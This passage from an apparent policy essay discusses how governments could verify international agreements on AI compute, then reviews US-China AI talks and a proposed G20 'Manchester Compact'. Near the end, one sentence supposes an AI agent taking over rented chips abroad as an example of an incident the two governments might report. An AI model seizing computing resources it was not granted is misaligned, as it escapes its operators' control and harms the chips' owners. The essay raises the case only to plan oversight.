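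A monitoring device on the network cables might store a fingerprint of the data passing between chips, a short code that changes if the data change. Inspectors would later pick moments at random, and the operator would have to repeat the work from those moments on a small sealed cluster that both governments had examined. The new fingerprints should match the stored ones. If 1 per cent of the declared work were false, 300 random samples would include at least one false piece about 95 per cent of the time. However, chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so the test needs some tolerance, which a cheat could try to exploit.

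The two governments could build these devices together and choose at random which ones to install and which to take apart. Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway tried something similar by jointly developing a detector for nuclear warhead inspections. They designed it to show only whether an object contained the expected material and to keep the measurements secret.

Most of these methods are not ready to use. Baker and colleagues conclude that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. The methods for recognising AI training from power use and chip readings also need to be tested on a large working cluster. But satellite images, sales records, interviews and visits are available today.

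Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because they think physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre and question its engineers don't need a perfect sensor. The two papers agree about what is missing and differ mainly on how much access governments are likely to grant. An agreement between Washington and Beijing next year would have to rely on intrusive visits. To protect more secrets, the two governments would need to fund the devices now and wait until they are ready.

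### The US-China talks

According to Fudan University, American and Chinese officials first met for formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after their presidents agreed to a dialogue the previous November. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a new agreement to hold talks.

In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange by November. Neither the quoted passages nor the item-by-item summary in Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026) mentions compute. The White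 House did not say when the incident channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Trump also ruled out much of what a mutual scheme would require. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because America was at least a year ahead. If he thinks inspections would mainly help China catch up, he has little reason to allow them.

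The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released the remote-access rule. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The American government had not published its own account when NDTV published *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

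Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, he said the United States was tightening its limits on chips and remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this promise (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Compute oversight would not help much, because counting chips doesn't reveal whether an officer approved a strike.

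Compute has therefore come up between the two governments mainly as a trade dispute. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the remote-access rule, and NDTV reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The chip dispute was still unresolved after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the wider trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

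The incident channel could still be a modest start. Officials could agree that an AI agent taking over rented chips in the other country counts as an incident, and decide which facts about the chips and the account each side would send. Engineers from both countries could also test a power meter together in a third country, so that neither side would have to expose its own laboratories.

### The Manchester Compact

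Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should benefit from the technology.

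None of the four aims mentions compute, but compute records would help with the independent checks, because experts can't examine a developer they don't know about. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Britain could use them to propose a common unit for compute and a short list of facts for providers to record. Every later agreement would need this unit and list, and adopting them wouldn't commit anyone to inspections.

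Leaders would not sign the compact until 27 or 28 November 2027, in Manchester, and Burnham himself has said the world can't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts the plan with Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The G20 works by consensus, so Washington could block the text or insist on a vague one.

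G20 members have found it easy to agree on general language about AI. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, reviewed 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI as a race or a contest between countries. But the principles the G20 adopted in 2019 are not binding, and its members kept competing over chips throughout that period. Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, which make, trade or house chips, are not G20 members, so a G20 compact on compute would need a second agreement with them.
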